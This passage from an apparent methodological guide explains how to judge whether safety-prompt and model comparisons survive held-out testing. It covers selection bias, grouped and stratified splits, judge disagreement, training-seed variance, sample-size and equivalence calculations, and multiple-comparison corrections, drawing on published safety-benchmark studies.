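To see how many of the losses would recur, Zhang and Long took the 1,202 cells that had at least two runs with skills and two without. They set aside one run of each kind per cell, selected cells using the remaining runs, and checked the held-out runs of the selected cells. They repeated this over 2,000 random splits.

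| Reason for choosing the cells | Cells per split | Effect on the runs used to choose | Effect on held-out runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent loss with skills | About 123 | −56.2 | −9.9 | −16.8 to −2.7 |
| Score of at least 80% without skills | About 279 | −16.1 | −0.5 | −4.0 to +3.1 |

The second row shows that a filter can create a loss even when it doesn't select for losses. An agent that passed every run without skills can't improve, so a single failure with skills counts as a loss. Some of these agents had passed by luck, and on new runs they failed about as often without skills as with them.

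Cells chosen for an apparent loss still showed a loss on average in the held-out runs, so the apparent losses were not all noise. But Zhang and Long warn against treating the ratio of 9.9 to 56.2 as the share of the harm that was real. The cells may have very different true effects, and a temporary fault that spoiled several runs of the same kind would look like harm from the skills. The held-out runs also repeat the same tasks, so they don't show whether the losses would occur on new tasks.

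Zhang and Long also tested a rule that withholds skills whenever the agent scores at least 80% without them. On the recorded runs, the rule beat always loading the skills by 2.9 points. When they randomly shuffled the "with skills" and "without skills" labels within each cell, which removes any true effect, the rule still gained 4.5 points. On held-out runs, it gained 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.9.

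The paper illustrates the false gain with an agent that passes a task 70% of the time, with or without skills. This agent passes all three runs without skills 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). When that happens, the rule withholds the skills and counts the score as 100%, although the agent's true pass rate is 70%. Noise alone therefore adds about 10 points to the cell's average score.

The shuffling test would also work for safety prompts if the developer has both arms' responses to every item. The developer can randomly swap the arm labels within each item, apply the same filter, and measure the effect. Any effect that remains on average over many shuffles comes from the filter.

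### Keeping the items that separate the arms

In the first section's example, the new system prompt turned 14 unsafe responses safe and 6 safe ones unsafe, an effect of −4 points over 200 items. If the developer keeps only the 20 items on which the arms disagree, the baseline is unsafe on 14 and the new arm on 6, so the effect becomes −40 points. The evidence that the prompt helps is hardly any stronger, because the standard error also grows about tenfold. If the developer instead drops the 6 items on which the new prompt did worse, perhaps because they look mislabelled, the effect becomes −7.2 points. Dropping items this way would bias the result toward the new prompt even if the arms were identical.

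Items that separate models are attractive because many items separate none. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured this for twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. If k of the twelve models answer an item correctly, the item separates k × (12 − k) of the 66 pairs of models. All twelve models answered 143 items correctly and all twelve got another 5 wrong, so these 148 items separated no pairs. A third of the items accounted for 68.9% of the total separation.

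Designers of exams for people have long used a related measure, *item discrimination*. For language models, it is the correlation between models' scores on one item and their scores on the whole test. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, calculated it on some of their 70 models and checked it on the others. When they held out the 14 best models, items that separated the weaker models well often failed to separate the stronger ones. Discrimination carried over better when they divided the models at random. Removing up to 20% of the items, starting with the least discriminating, made scores slightly less noisy but shifted the models' estimated accuracy. They advised against the method.

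They also tested sets of 100 items that other researchers had selected with *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. On one science benchmark, ten small models averaged 46.2% on the selected items and 39.7% on the full test. On some benchmarks, the smaller sets reversed the order of up to 12% of the pairs among the 70 models.

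Researchers have continued to use item discrimination, often with better separation between choosing and scoring:

- *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) estimates the properties of items from 90% of its models and tests the method on the other 10%. It drops items with a discrimination below 0.1 and items that more than 95% of models answer correctly.
- *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) uses item difficulty and discrimination to estimate ability, and selects different items for each model. It also found that many items with low discrimination were mislabelled, which is a good reason to inspect them.
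- In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), one of the methods under comparison selects items using only the training portion of each split.
- *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) compared 15 filtering options on held-out data, one of which was to keep every item. The narrow filters left too few items for its statistical model to beat a trivial baseline.

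Item-selection rules designed for ability tests can work badly for safety tests. With 30 arms, an item that only one arm fails has a safe rate of 96.7%, so a 95% cutoff would remove it. But a dangerous response that only one arm gives may be what a safety comparison is meant to detect. Selecting different items for each arm would also make it impossible to compute paired differences.

### Choosing a harm category afterwards

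Safety benchmarks usually divide their items into categories such as harassment and self-harm, and a researcher may report the category with the largest change. Suppose a useless prompt is run on 200 items, 25 in each of eight categories, and its labels differ from the baseline's on one item in ten. The standard error for one category is 6.3 points. With the earlier value of m for eight choices, the best-looking category would show an effect of roughly −9 points on average. That is four times the bias from choosing among eight prompts on all 200 items, largely because each category has only 25 items.

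Someone who quoted only one category of results from the GPT-5.5 report could present the new model as either safer or more dangerous than GPT-5.4 Thinking. On the benchmark of difficult conversations, GPT-5.5's unsafe rate was lower in three of the nine categories and higher in six. The differences ranged from −3.2 points for harassment to +7.5 points for both extremism and hate. OpenAI published all nine results and reported that most of the increases were not statistically significant.

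OpenAI also traced the hate score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Such corrections are worth making, but checking labels only where a new model looks worse can introduce bias, because it removes only the errors that count against the model. To avoid this, an evaluator can check a random sample of labels from every category without knowing which model wrote the responses.

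The Astra report compares the model with its predecessor in six areas of behaviour toward users under 18. OpenAI names eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities as the areas with the largest gains. Astra did better in all six, so the general improvement doesn't depend on which areas OpenAI chose to name. But the largest gains are the most likely to be partly due to luck.

A held-out split corrects this selection because an item's category depends on its topic, not on any response. If the judge assigned categories after reading the responses, the arms could have different items in the same category. In the example, the held-out estimate would also use only about 25 items.

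### Leaving out the items that an arm did not answer

Two arms given the same items may answer different subsets of them. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) trained a language model to write shorter and plainer Korean, and later gave it separate safety training. Han tested each version on 8,139 questions about social groups, where each question lacks the information needed to answer it. The correct response is "unknown", and choosing the group that fits a stereotype counts as a stereotyped answer.

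| | Original model | After style training | After style and safety training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | 81.4% | 80.1% | 92.8% |
| Stereotyped, as a share of all items | 16.0% | 17.2% | 6.7% |
| Stereotyped, as a share of answered items | 86.2% | 86.2% | 93.0% |

(The last column leaves out 148 unreadable responses.)

Safety training cut stereotyped answers by more than half, but their share of answered items rose from 86.2% to 93.0%. The model would therefore look more biased if only answered items were counted. After style training, the model gave 1,397 stereotyped answers. Safety training replaced 827 of them with "unknown" and added only 11 on items where the model had previously said "unknown". It removed an even larger proportion of the answers that went against the stereotype, so the remaining answers were more often stereotyped.

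In Han's counts for the 564 items that both versions answered, 93.4% of the answers were stereotyped before safety training and 92.9% after it, so the apparent increase disappears. These items are not a fair sample either, since they are the ones the model still answered after it was trained to abstain.

Looking only at answered items can also hide a change. After style training, stereotyped answers stayed at 86.2% of answered items but rose by 1.1 points as a share of all items, because the model answered more often. The size of this increase is uncertain, since it ranged from 0.6 to 1.2 points across Han's three random seeds, and only the largest increase was clearly distinguishable from zero.

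Han separates the two influences with an exact identity. Let A be the share of items answered, L the stereotyped share of those answers, and S = A × L the stereotyped share of all items. With 0 for the first arm and 1 for the second,

> S₁ − S₀ = L₀ × (A₁ − A₀) + A₁ × (L₁ − L₀)

The first term comes from answering more or less often, and the second from giving a different mix of answers. In 17 comparisons between trained versions and the original model, the first term ranged from −13.4 to +1.5 points, while the second never exceeded 0.45. Han cautions that the model's underlying preferences may have changed even though the second term is small, because L₀ and L₁ describe different sets of questions.

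A held-out split can't correct this problem. The gap in the answered-only share isn't due to luck, so applying the same rule to new items would reproduce it, however many there were. The remedy is to compute each arm's share over all the items and count "unknown" or a refusal as an outcome.

The analysis also needs a rule for handling unreadable responses. Han read the 148 excluded responses and found that 42 contained a choice, 34 of them stereotyped. One rule Han had considered would have counted all 148 as going against the stereotype.

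## What should be split off, and what does the result then generalise to?

A held-out result generalises only over the things that differ between the two splits. If the held-out items are new but come from the same benchmark, use the same jailbreak templates and are scored by the same judge, the result supports a claim about more items of that kind. It gives no evidence about other templates or judges. An evaluator therefore has to decide which claim to make before splitting the data.

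### New responses to the same items

The smallest thing an evaluator can hold out is a response, as Zhang and Long did with the SkillsBench runs. This check removes the effect of chance in a model's word choice and supports the claim that an arm would behave similarly if it answered the same items again. That may be all a developer needs if the items are a fixed list, such as 50 requests that a chatbot must always refuse. The check doesn't support a claim about requests that aren't on the list.

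A confidence interval can be limited to this level even when the items are new. In *The Safety Operator*, the test model answered each of 100 harmful test prompts five times, and the intervals come from the spread between those five passes. They show how much the result would vary if the model answered the same 100 prompts again. The paper acknowledges this and relies on its held-out split for the claim about unseen prompts. The split removes the selection effect, but the intervals still don't show how much the result would vary with a different set of 100 held-out prompts.

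### New items from the same pool

The two-split procedure normally holds out items. In a typical case, *Safety Direction Adapter* splits 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks 60:40. Each prompt falls on only one side, but both sides include prompts from every benchmark, so the paper claims only that its repair generalises within this suite of benchmarks, not to prompts from other sources. Holding out items is the right check for someone who expects future requests to resemble the benchmark, or who mainly wants to know how much the selection inflated a result.

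Random assignment makes splits equally difficult on average, but a single random draw can leave one noticeably harder than another. *The Safety Operator* divides 300 pairs of prompts, each with a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject, into three splits of 100 pairs. Plain random splitting left gaps between splits of up to 5.2 percentage points in the baseline's attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complied with) and up to 8.0 points in the share of harmless requests it wrongly refused.

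Gaps of this size can easily arise by chance. If two random sets of 100 items have a true unsafe rate of 15% and the model answers each item once, the difference between their measured rates has a standard deviation of 5.0 points. Such gaps matter because the size of an arm's effect often depends on how hard the items are. Suppose a safety prompt halves the chance of an unsafe answer on every item, and the baseline's unsafe rate is 17% on the development split and 12% on the held-out split. The prompt's effect then goes from −8.5 points to −6.0, which looks like shrinkage caused by selection even though no selection took place.

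*Stratification* prevents most of this. The evaluator sorts the items into strata, which are groups of similar items, and divides each stratum evenly between the splits. *The Safety Operator* does it in three steps:

1. The researchers ran the baseline on every pair and sorted the pairs by harm category, by how often the harmful request succeeded (never, less than half the time, or at least half) and by how often the model refused the harmless one.
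2. They dealt out the pairs in each stratum to the three splits in turn, keeping each harmful request with its harmless counterpart.
3. A program then proposed up to 50,000 swaps between splits and accepted those that didn't worsen the balance.

The baseline's attack success rate, calculated from the scores used for balancing, was 14.3% on the training split and 14.6% on both the evaluation and test splits. These rates were close partly because the program had arranged the prompts to make those scores match. The researchers then ran the baseline afresh, ten times on each split, and got the 15.2%, 15.6% and 13.8% mentioned earlier, which put the gap between the evaluation and test splits just inside their 2-point limit. The paper calls the splits statistically interchangeable because their confidence intervals overlap, but that claim is too strong. The intervals extended up to 2.7 points either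 side, so a real difference of a point or two could have gone undetected.

Stratifying in this way uses the baseline's results on items that will later be held out. This is harmless if those results don't influence the choice of arm and the final comparison uses new responses. However, the balance depends on the model. The researchers measured difficulty on Gemma 3 1B and kept the same splits when they tested the 4B version, for which different prompts may be difficult.

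Well-matched splits can also both be unrepresentative in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 200 of the 300 pairs in imitation of the 100 originals. Each split has about the same mix of original and generated pairs, so agreement between the splits doesn't show how the arms would handle prompts from another writer.

### New templates, categories or attack families

Many safety items are variations on a template. For example, a tester may insert many different harmful requests into the same jailbreak template, such as an instruction to play a character who has no rules. A random split puts variations on the same template on both sides, so the held-out data repeats much of the luck that influenced the choice.

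Suppose the 400 items in the earlier example consist of 40 templates with ten requests each. Suppose also, as the extreme case, that each arm is either safe on all ten of a template's items or unsafe on all ten. As before, none of the eight safety prompts has any effect over the whole population of templates, and any two arms differ on a tenth of them. The earlier formula for the bias still roughly applies, with templates in place of items.

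| | Random split | Split by template |
|---|---|---|
| Templates in the development split | 40 | 20 |
| Templates in the held-out split | The same 40 | The other 20 |
| Winner's average effect in development | −5.0 | −7.1 |
| Winner's average effect on held-out items | −5.0 | 0 |

(For simplicity, the random split has five items from each template on each side.)

With the random split, the held-out check confirms a five-point improvement that doesn't exist. The winning prompt happened to do well on these templates, and the held-out requests use the same ones. Writing more requests for each template wouldn't help. A *grouped split* keeps all the requests from a template on the same side, so the winner's effect on the held-out templates averages zero.

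With the grouped split, the developer chooses among the prompts on only 20 templates, which increases the bias in development. The held-out estimate is also much noisier, with a standard error of about 7.1 points. The ordinary formula would give 2.2 points because it counts 200 separate items, but this example has only 20 independent observations. Real templates have less influence than this because the inserted request matters too. A random split comes closer to giving the right answer as the template's influence shrinks.

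The groups held out have to match the claim being made. Two templates that both rely on role-play may be as alike as two items from one template, so a claim about new attack families requires holding out whole families. Grouping by harm category is the opposite of stratifying by it, because stratification puts every category on both sides of the split. An evaluator can combine the two methods by keeping all of a template's items in the same split while balancing harm categories and difficulty between the splits.

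### How much grouping changed the results in *False Floors*

Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared random and grouped splits on real safety data. They studied safety routers, programs that send each request to whichever of several models is likely to handle it most safely. Evaluators compare a router with the safest single model, and a major routing benchmark picks that model after seeing the test results. Bhatti and Vaddina compared this hindsight choice with a model chosen on separate data, as a developer would have to choose it. The difference in harm between the two comes partly from luck in the hindsight winner's score and partly from a real loss when the model chosen earlier isn't the safest on the new items.

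Their main data came from HELM Safety, a public collection of model responses, and covered 44 models and 393 harmful requests in seven categories. With random splits, the model chosen in advance was worse than the hindsight choice by 0.3 points when choosing between two models, and by 3.0 points when choosing among all 44. With whole categories held out, the gaps were 4.5 and 11.3 points. The safest model on some kinds of harm is often not the safest on others, and a random split can't reveal this because it puts every kind of harm on both sides.

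The same pattern appeared on AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in a tool's output can hijack an AI agent. With two to five models to choose from, the difference was 0.3 to 0.4 points under random splits and 2.7 to 2.8 points under splits that held out whole suites of tasks. This comparison covers only one family of attacks, so it supports a claim about new tasks but not new attacks.

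The type of split changed whether the router did better than the hindsight choice. On HELM Safety with random splits, the router caused less harm on average than the hindsight choice, by 1.5 to 3.6 points depending on the number of models. With categories held out, it caused more harm, by 3.6 to 8.2 points. The router relies on a predictor of which requests each model will fail. Such predictors are commonly scored by AUROC, the probability that a request the model fails gets a higher risk score than one it handles safely, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The predictor scored 0.86 with random splits and 0.65 with categories held out. When the test requests come from familiar categories, the predictor can work largely by recognising the category.

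To test how general this was, Bhatti and Vaddina repeated the comparison on seven sets of safety data selected by rules fixed in advance. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between the model chosen in advance and the one chosen in hindsight when there are two candidates.

| Data | Items | Groups | Random split | Groups held out | 95% interval for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
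| HELM Safety, harmful requests | 393 | 7 | 0.26 | 4.54 | 3.29 to 4.91 |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | 4 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.07 to 0.98 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| HarmBench | 2,210 | 16 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.02 to 0.23 |
| HELM Safety, XSTest prompts | 200 | 8 | 0.22 | 0.44 | −0.13 to 0.35 |
| HELM Safety, simple safety tests | 99 | 5 | 0.74 | 0.64 | −0.41 to 0.47 |
| XSTest | 200 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.27 to 0.08 |

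The increase was clearly above zero in three of the seven. In three of the other four, some models had no harmful responses, which leaves little room for a bad choice. The increase in the first row is far larger than the rest and depends heavily on one category. When Bhatti and Vaddina removed the 100 copyright requests, the increase on HELM Safety fell from 4.1 points to 1.1 (by a slightly different calculation from the table's). Their intervals also treat the categories as fixed, so they don't include the uncertainty from which categories the benchmark happened to include.

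On a benchmark of general ability with 20 models, the hindsight choice had no advantage even when whole datasets were held out. So a grouped split doesn't always give a worse result than a random one, but an evaluator can't tell in advance whether it will. Bhatti and Vaddina also accept that a random split is appropriate when a deployed system will keep receiving the kinds of request it was developed on. That is rarely true of safety tests, because attackers look for approaches that the developer hasn't tried.

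### A new benchmark

Holding out a whole benchmark also changes who wrote the items, their format and usually how they are scored. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) gave an early large-scale example in *Tülu 3*, a family of open language models. For each skill, they divided the benchmarks into development and unseen sets. In mathematics, they developed on MATH and GSM8K and kept DeepMind Mathematics unseen. They didn't look at the unseen scores while choosing training data, algorithms and settings, so the final unseen scores could show whether those choices suited only the development benchmarks.

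Tülu 3's evaluation had an unseen benchmark for every skill except safety. The smallest Tülu 3 model scored 85.5 on safety, against 75.2 for Meta's model built on the same base, but both figures are averages over six tests from the development suite. The lead may well be real, since ten points is a lot, but the unseen tests can't confirm it.

Some unseen benchmarks are also more similar than others to the development benchmarks. MMLU-Pro, one of the unseen knowledge tests, is a harder revision of MMLU, which Lambert and colleagues used in development. Success on MMLU-Pro is therefore weaker evidence of general improvement than success on an unrelated test would be.

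A smaller effect on a new benchmark is hard to interpret by itself. Selection may have inflated the development effect, or the arm may work less well on the new kind of item. Holding out items from the original pool as well helps to separate these explanations. Suppose a safety prompt has an effect of −6 points in development, −3 on held-out items from the same pool and −1 on a new benchmark. Apart from chance, the change from −6 to −3 comes from selection, and the change from −3 to −1 comes from the switch to a new benchmark.

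### What splitting the items leaves unchanged

The same judge usually labels both splits. If it labels answers as safe because they are polite, a system prompt that makes the chatbot more polite will look safer on both splits. Adding held-out items will make that result look more certain without correcting the error.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of split. *Safety Direction Adapter* uses three language models as judges and takes the majority verdict. All three agreed on only 22% of about 276,000 responses. On the held-out prompts, the repair raised the average safety score of eight small Llama models by 8.5 points under the majority rule. The gain on the same responses was 26.6 points when a single vote for "safe" was enough, and 1.2 points under a rule that mostly looked for refusal phrases. For some groups of models, relying on only one judge turned the gain into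 a loss.

Bhatti and Vaddina found that the direction of their result was more robust than its size. For choices between two models on HELM Safety, the difference was larger with categories held out under each of the two judges. It was 2.9 points against 0.2 under the first judge, and 4.3 against 0.2 under the second. But with all 44 models, the 11.3-point difference came from combining the two judges' labels, and it was 1.2 points under the first judge alone.

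An evaluator can also hold out a judge, using one that played no part in development to label the stored held-out responses. This requires no new responses from the arms. A person can also label a random sample of the stored responses.

*The training seed* is the number that sets the random choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. Two models trained by the same method with different seeds can differ in safety. If a researcher trains an arm once, its measured effect on n held-out items is

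> D = μ + u + e
>
> variance of D = τ² + v / n

Here μ is the method's average effect over many training runs, and u is this run's chance deviation from that average, with standard deviation τ. The last term, e, is the noise from the items and responses, with variance v per item. Adding items reduces v / n but not τ². Suppose τ is 2 points and the labels differ on one item in ten. The total standard error is then 3.0 points with 200 held-out items and 2.1 with 2,000, and adding more items cannot bring it below 2.

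The held-out check doesn't remove this luck either, because the advantage is a real property of the trained model. If a researcher trains one model by each of eight equally good methods, the safest one will on average be about 2.8 points safer than is typical for its method (1.42 × 2) because of its seed, even if the test has unlimited items. A developer who deploys that model keeps the benefit, but someone who trains a new model by the same method will on average lose it. To make a claim about the method, researchers need to train each arm several times. Averaging over R runs reduces τ² to τ² / R, and the spread between the runs, as with Han's three seeds, gives a rough idea of τ. The problem doesn't arise when the arms are system prompts for a single model, since they all use the same trained weights.

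*The model version* also limits the claim. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, the average safety gain was only 1.3 points for four larger Llama models, far below the figure for the small ones. Even among the eight small models, three ended up worse on the average of the paper's four scores, which also cover cyber misuse, refusals of harmless requests and general ability. Testing more prompts on one model would not have revealed this variation between models. A developer who uses a hosted model has the same problem over time, because the provider may replace the model while keeping its name. The developer then has to measure the effect of a safety prompt again on the new version.

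## How many held-out items are needed, and when has an effect survived?

The developer in the eight-prompt example held out 200 items because that was half of what they had. Whether 200 is enough depends on the size of the effect they hope to confirm and on how often the two arms' labels differ. The developer can use a formula to calculate the required sample size from these two numbers before running the held-out items.

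### The sample-size formula

At the *5% level*, an evaluator accepts an effect only if its 95% interval excludes zero. An arm with no effect passes this test in one experiment in twenty. *Power* is the chance that an arm with a real effect passes the test, and researchers commonly aim for 80%.

Let Δ be the size of the true effect, written as a proportion, and q, as before, the share of items on which the two arms' labels differ. The square of an item's difference dᵢ is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they agree, so the average square is q. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which is also the expression Hu and Tang use:

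> v = q − Δ²
>
> SE = √(v / n)

The interval excludes zero when the measured effect is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. In 80% of experiments, the measured effect falls short of the true one by no more than 0.84 standard errors. For 80% power, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

> Δ = 2.80 × √(v / n)
>
> n = 7.85 × (q − Δ²) / Δ²

In the example, q is 10%. To detect a reduction of 4 percentage points, the developer needs 7.85 × 0.0984 / 0.0016, or about 480 held-out items. If each arm had its own items, v would be the sum of the two arms' variances, p(1 − p) for each. With unsafe rates of 15% and 11%, that sum is 0.2254, so the developer would need about 1,100 items per arm.

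| True reduction | Paired items, q = 5% | Paired items, q = 10% | Paired items, q = 20% | Separate items, per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,920 | 4,700 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 | 2,000 |
| 4 points | 240 | 480 | 970 | 1,100 |
| 6 points | 100 | 210 | 430 | 460 |

(All figures are for 80% power at the 5% level. The last column assumes a baseline unsafe rate of 15%.)

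With 200 paired items, the interval is about ±4.4 points and the power to detect a 4-point reduction is 44%. So if the chosen prompt reduces unsafe responses by 4 points, which is more than a quarter of them, the developer's check will more likely than not fail to confirm it.

The developer can estimate q from the development split but shouldn't take Δ from there, because choosing the best-scoring prompt inflates its measured effect. Suppose the chosen prompt had a measured effect of −6 points in development. The table gives 210 items for that effect, but if the true effect is −4, a check of that size will detect it only about 45% of the time. A better value for Δ is the smallest reduction that would justify using the prompt.

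Many published safety tests are too small for effects of this size. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that commonly used sets of harmful prompts typically contain 100 to 500 items, and that researchers often test on a subset, in one case of only 40. If a model gives harmful answers to 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The paper also shows that key results from one frontier lab's study would be inconclusive on the public datasets alone. Splitting a set makes the problem worse, because a researcher who holds out half of a 300-prompt benchmark can reliably detect only effects of about 7 points or more on that half, if the two arms' labels differ on one item in ten.

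The formula is unreliable with very few items. Among 40 items, the two arms' labels would differ on about four, and only those four help to show which arm is safer. If the arms are equally safe, each differing label is equally likely to favour either one, so all four will favour the same arm in one test in eight. An exact test needs at least six differing labels to reach significance at the 5% level, even when all of them favour the same arm.

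### Four verdicts

Suppose the developer claimed in advance that the chosen prompt makes the chatbot safer. The held-out interval can then support four verdicts.

| Verdict | 95% interval | Example, in points | Held-out items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | Entirely below zero | −5.0 (−9.4 to −0.6) | 200 |
| Contradicted | Entirely above zero | +6.0 (+1.6 to +10.4) | 200 |
| Equivalent within 3 points | Entirely between −3 and +3 | −0.5 (−2.3 to +1.3) | 1,200 |
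| Unresolved | None of the above | −2.5 (−6.9 to +1.9) | 200 |

The result in the last row is compatible with a reduction of almost 7 points, which would be excellent, and with an increase of almost 2, so it doesn't refute the claim. The developer has learned only that a very large effect in either direction is unlikely, and needs more items to learn more.

The verdict also depends on how strong the claim was. A measured change of −1.0 points in unsafe responses, with an interval from −5.4 to +3.4, doesn't settle whether the prompt makes the chatbot safer, but it contradicts the claim that the prompt reduces unsafe responses by at least 6 points.

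To claim that two arms are practically the same, an evaluator has to show it directly, usually with a pair of one-sided tests (TOST). The evaluator chooses a margin, here 3 points, and tests whether the effect is above −3 and whether it is below +3, each at the 5% level. The arms count as equivalent only if both tests succeed. In the table's example, the standard error is 0.91 points, so the estimate of −0.5 is 2.7 standard errors above −3 and 3.8 below +3. Both distances exceed the 1.645 standard errors that each test requires. TOST gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval lies between −3 and +3, so the table's 95% criterion is slightly stricter.

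Equivalence takes many items. With 200, the 90% interval is ±3.7 points and can't fit inside a 3-point margin even if the measured effect is exactly zero. If the arms truly have the same unsafe rate, the developer needs about 950 items for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 3 points:

> n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × q / margin² = 8.57 × 0.10 / 0.0009

The evaluator must fix the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick 7 points and declare the unresolved example equivalent. A very large test can show both that an effect exists and that it is smaller than the margin. For example, an effect of −1.5 points measured on 5,000 items has an interval from about −2.4 to −0.6, so the improvement is confirmed but smaller than the 3 points the developer considered important.

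### When the held-out effect is smaller

Suppose the winning prompt's measured effect was −6.0 points in development (interval −10.4 to −1.6) and −2.5 points on the held-out items (interval −6.9 to +1.9). The held-out effect is less than half as large and isn't statistically significant, but its interval includes −6.0 as well as zero, so the result doesn't show that the prompt failed its check.

An effect normally shrinks on held-out data, even when the prompt works. If the development effect was −6 points and the true effect is −4, the held-out effect will be closer to zero than −6 in about four checks out of five. An evaluator who treated shrinkage as failure would therefore reject most real improvements. An effect has survived if the held-out interval supports the claim, whatever the development figure was.

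Losing significance doesn't show that the prompt behaves differently on the two splits either. To test that, the developer has to compare the two effects directly. They differ by 3.5 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points (2.24 × √2), so the interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +9.7. This comparison still exaggerates the difference, because selection pushed the development effect away from zero. If all eight prompts were equally good, selection alone would produce an expected gap of 2.25 points.

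Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, reports a similar pair of results. Zhang took 30 failed attempts by a language-model agent at household tasks in a text simulation, returned to an earlier step in each, and tried a different action. In one analysis, choosing the action that had succeeded most often in trial runs raised the success rate by 7.5 points (interval 0.8 to 16.7) compared with taking the first action on the list. In a later measurement with fresh runs, the gain was 0.8 points (interval −1.3 to +3.8). Zhang called the later result unresolved rather than a failed replication. The later measurement also allowed a much wider choice of steps, so the two didn't measure quite the same thing.

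Zhang did not pool the two results. Pooling would narrow the interval, and in the developer's case it would give an effect of −4.25 points with an interval from about −7.3 to −1.2, which excludes zero. But the developer used half of the pooled data to choose the prompt, so the pooled estimate keeps half of the selection bias, about 1.1 points when all the prompts are equally good. If none of the prompts works, the pooled interval will still lie entirely on the safe side of zero in about 9% of experiments, compared with 2.5% for the held-out interval alone. A developer who wants a narrower interval has to collect more held-out items.

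Some researchers use a weaker criterion, requiring only that an effect have the same sign in both halves of the data. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this when predicting what a language model would learn from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They searched for text features that were unusually common in the preferred responses within particular groups of examples. They ranked the feature-group combinations by effect size, recomputed each effect on two halves of the data, and kept the combinations whose signs agreed.

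The same-sign rule is easy to apply, but many effects that are only noise will pass it. If a useless prompt is chosen on one split, it will still look safer than the baseline on the other split half the time. The rule is even more lenient if the search used both halves. An effect that is two standard errors from zero over the whole dataset by luck alone will have the same sign in both halves about 95% of the time. Bhalla and colleagues had stronger evidence because they trained a model on the data. The changes they predicted in the model's responses correlated closely with the changes they observed (R² = 0.9 for this version of their method).

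### Taking several arms forward

A developer may want to check the three best prompts instead of one. If all three are useless and the developer tests each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 14%. *Holm's correction* keeps this chance at or below 5%.

The Holm correction uses *p-values*. A p-value is the probability of measuring an effect at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect is zero. The developer sorts the k p-values, one per arm, from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / k, the next with 0.05 / (k − 1), and so on. At the first p-value that exceeds its threshold, the developer stops and treats the effects for that arm and all the remaining ones as not significant.

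| Prompt | Held-out effect | p-value | Holm's threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5.8 | 0.009 | 0.017 | Yes |
| B | −5.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes |
| C | −2.5 | 0.26 | 0.05 | No |

The simpler Bonferroni correction would compare all three p-values with 0.017, and prompt B would fail. Holm's method can relax the later thresholds and still keep the chance of accepting any useless prompt at or below 0.05. Suppose u of the k prompts are useless. Before the procedure accepts its first useless prompt, it can have accepted at most the k − u prompts that work, so the threshold at that point is no higher than 0.05 / u. Each useless prompt has a 0.05 / u chance of a p-value that low, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most 0.05. This holds even if the p-values aren't independent, which matters here because all the prompts share a baseline and a set of items.

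Testing more arms requires more items. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point reduction at the strictest of three thresholds, the developer needs about 640 held-out items instead of 480. The correction applies only to decisions about which effects are real, not to their estimated sizes. If the three prompts are equally good and the developer reports only the best held-out effect, that figure will be about 1.3 points too favourable, so the developer should report all three.

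Hu and Tang tested whether their self-improvement loops' final scores were less inflated when a model selected its instructions on 256 items instead of 16. The inflation fell by about 15 points in three settings, and all three results remained significant after Holm's correction. In the fourth, which used customer messages to a bank, it fell by 10.5 points, but the corrected p-value was 0.058. That result is unresolved, and it doesn't show that the fourth setting differs from the other three.

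### Repeated responses and repeated training

Evaluators often collect several responses to each item and can easily count them as if they came from different items. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) tested five language models on harmful requests in seven areas. Each area had 20 scenarios, and each model answered the harmful version of each scenario three times, giving 300 responses per area. Three answers from one model to one scenario tend to be alike, so they carry less information than three answers to different scenarios.

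To allow for this, Bugaud used a *cluster bootstrap*, which resamples the 100 model–scenario pairs in an area and keeps each pair's three responses together. Its intervals were about 1.4 times wider than those computed as if every response were independent. For human trafficking, where the models complied with 14.7% of requests, the interval ran from 10.0% to 20.0%.

A standard formula shows how much information the repeats add. If k responses to the same item have correlation r, the variance is larger than for independent responses by a factor of

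> 1 + (k − 1) × r

Intervals 1.4 times wider mean a variance about twice as large, so with k = 3, r is about 0.5. Bugaud's 300 responses in each area therefore gave about as precise an estimate as roughly 150 independent ones would have.

To compare two arms, the evaluator can average the responses to each item within each arm, subtract one average from the other, and apply the earlier standard error formula with n as the number of items. Suppose the developer collects three responses per arm for each of the 200 held-out items. Treating them as 600 separate items would give an interval of ±2.5 points. If the repeated differences are as strongly correlated as Bugaud's responses, the correct interval is about ±3.5, which is still narrower than the ±4.4 from one response per arm for each item.

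Bugaud's intervals may still be too narrow for a claim about new scenarios, because all five models answered the same 20 scenarios. A scenario that is hard for one model to refuse is often hard for the others too, and differences between scenarios within an area accounted for 26% of the variance in Bugaud's scores. For that claim, the bootstrap should draw whole scenarios, each with all five models' responses. Evaluators can choose the right cluster by asking what would be new if someone repeated the study.

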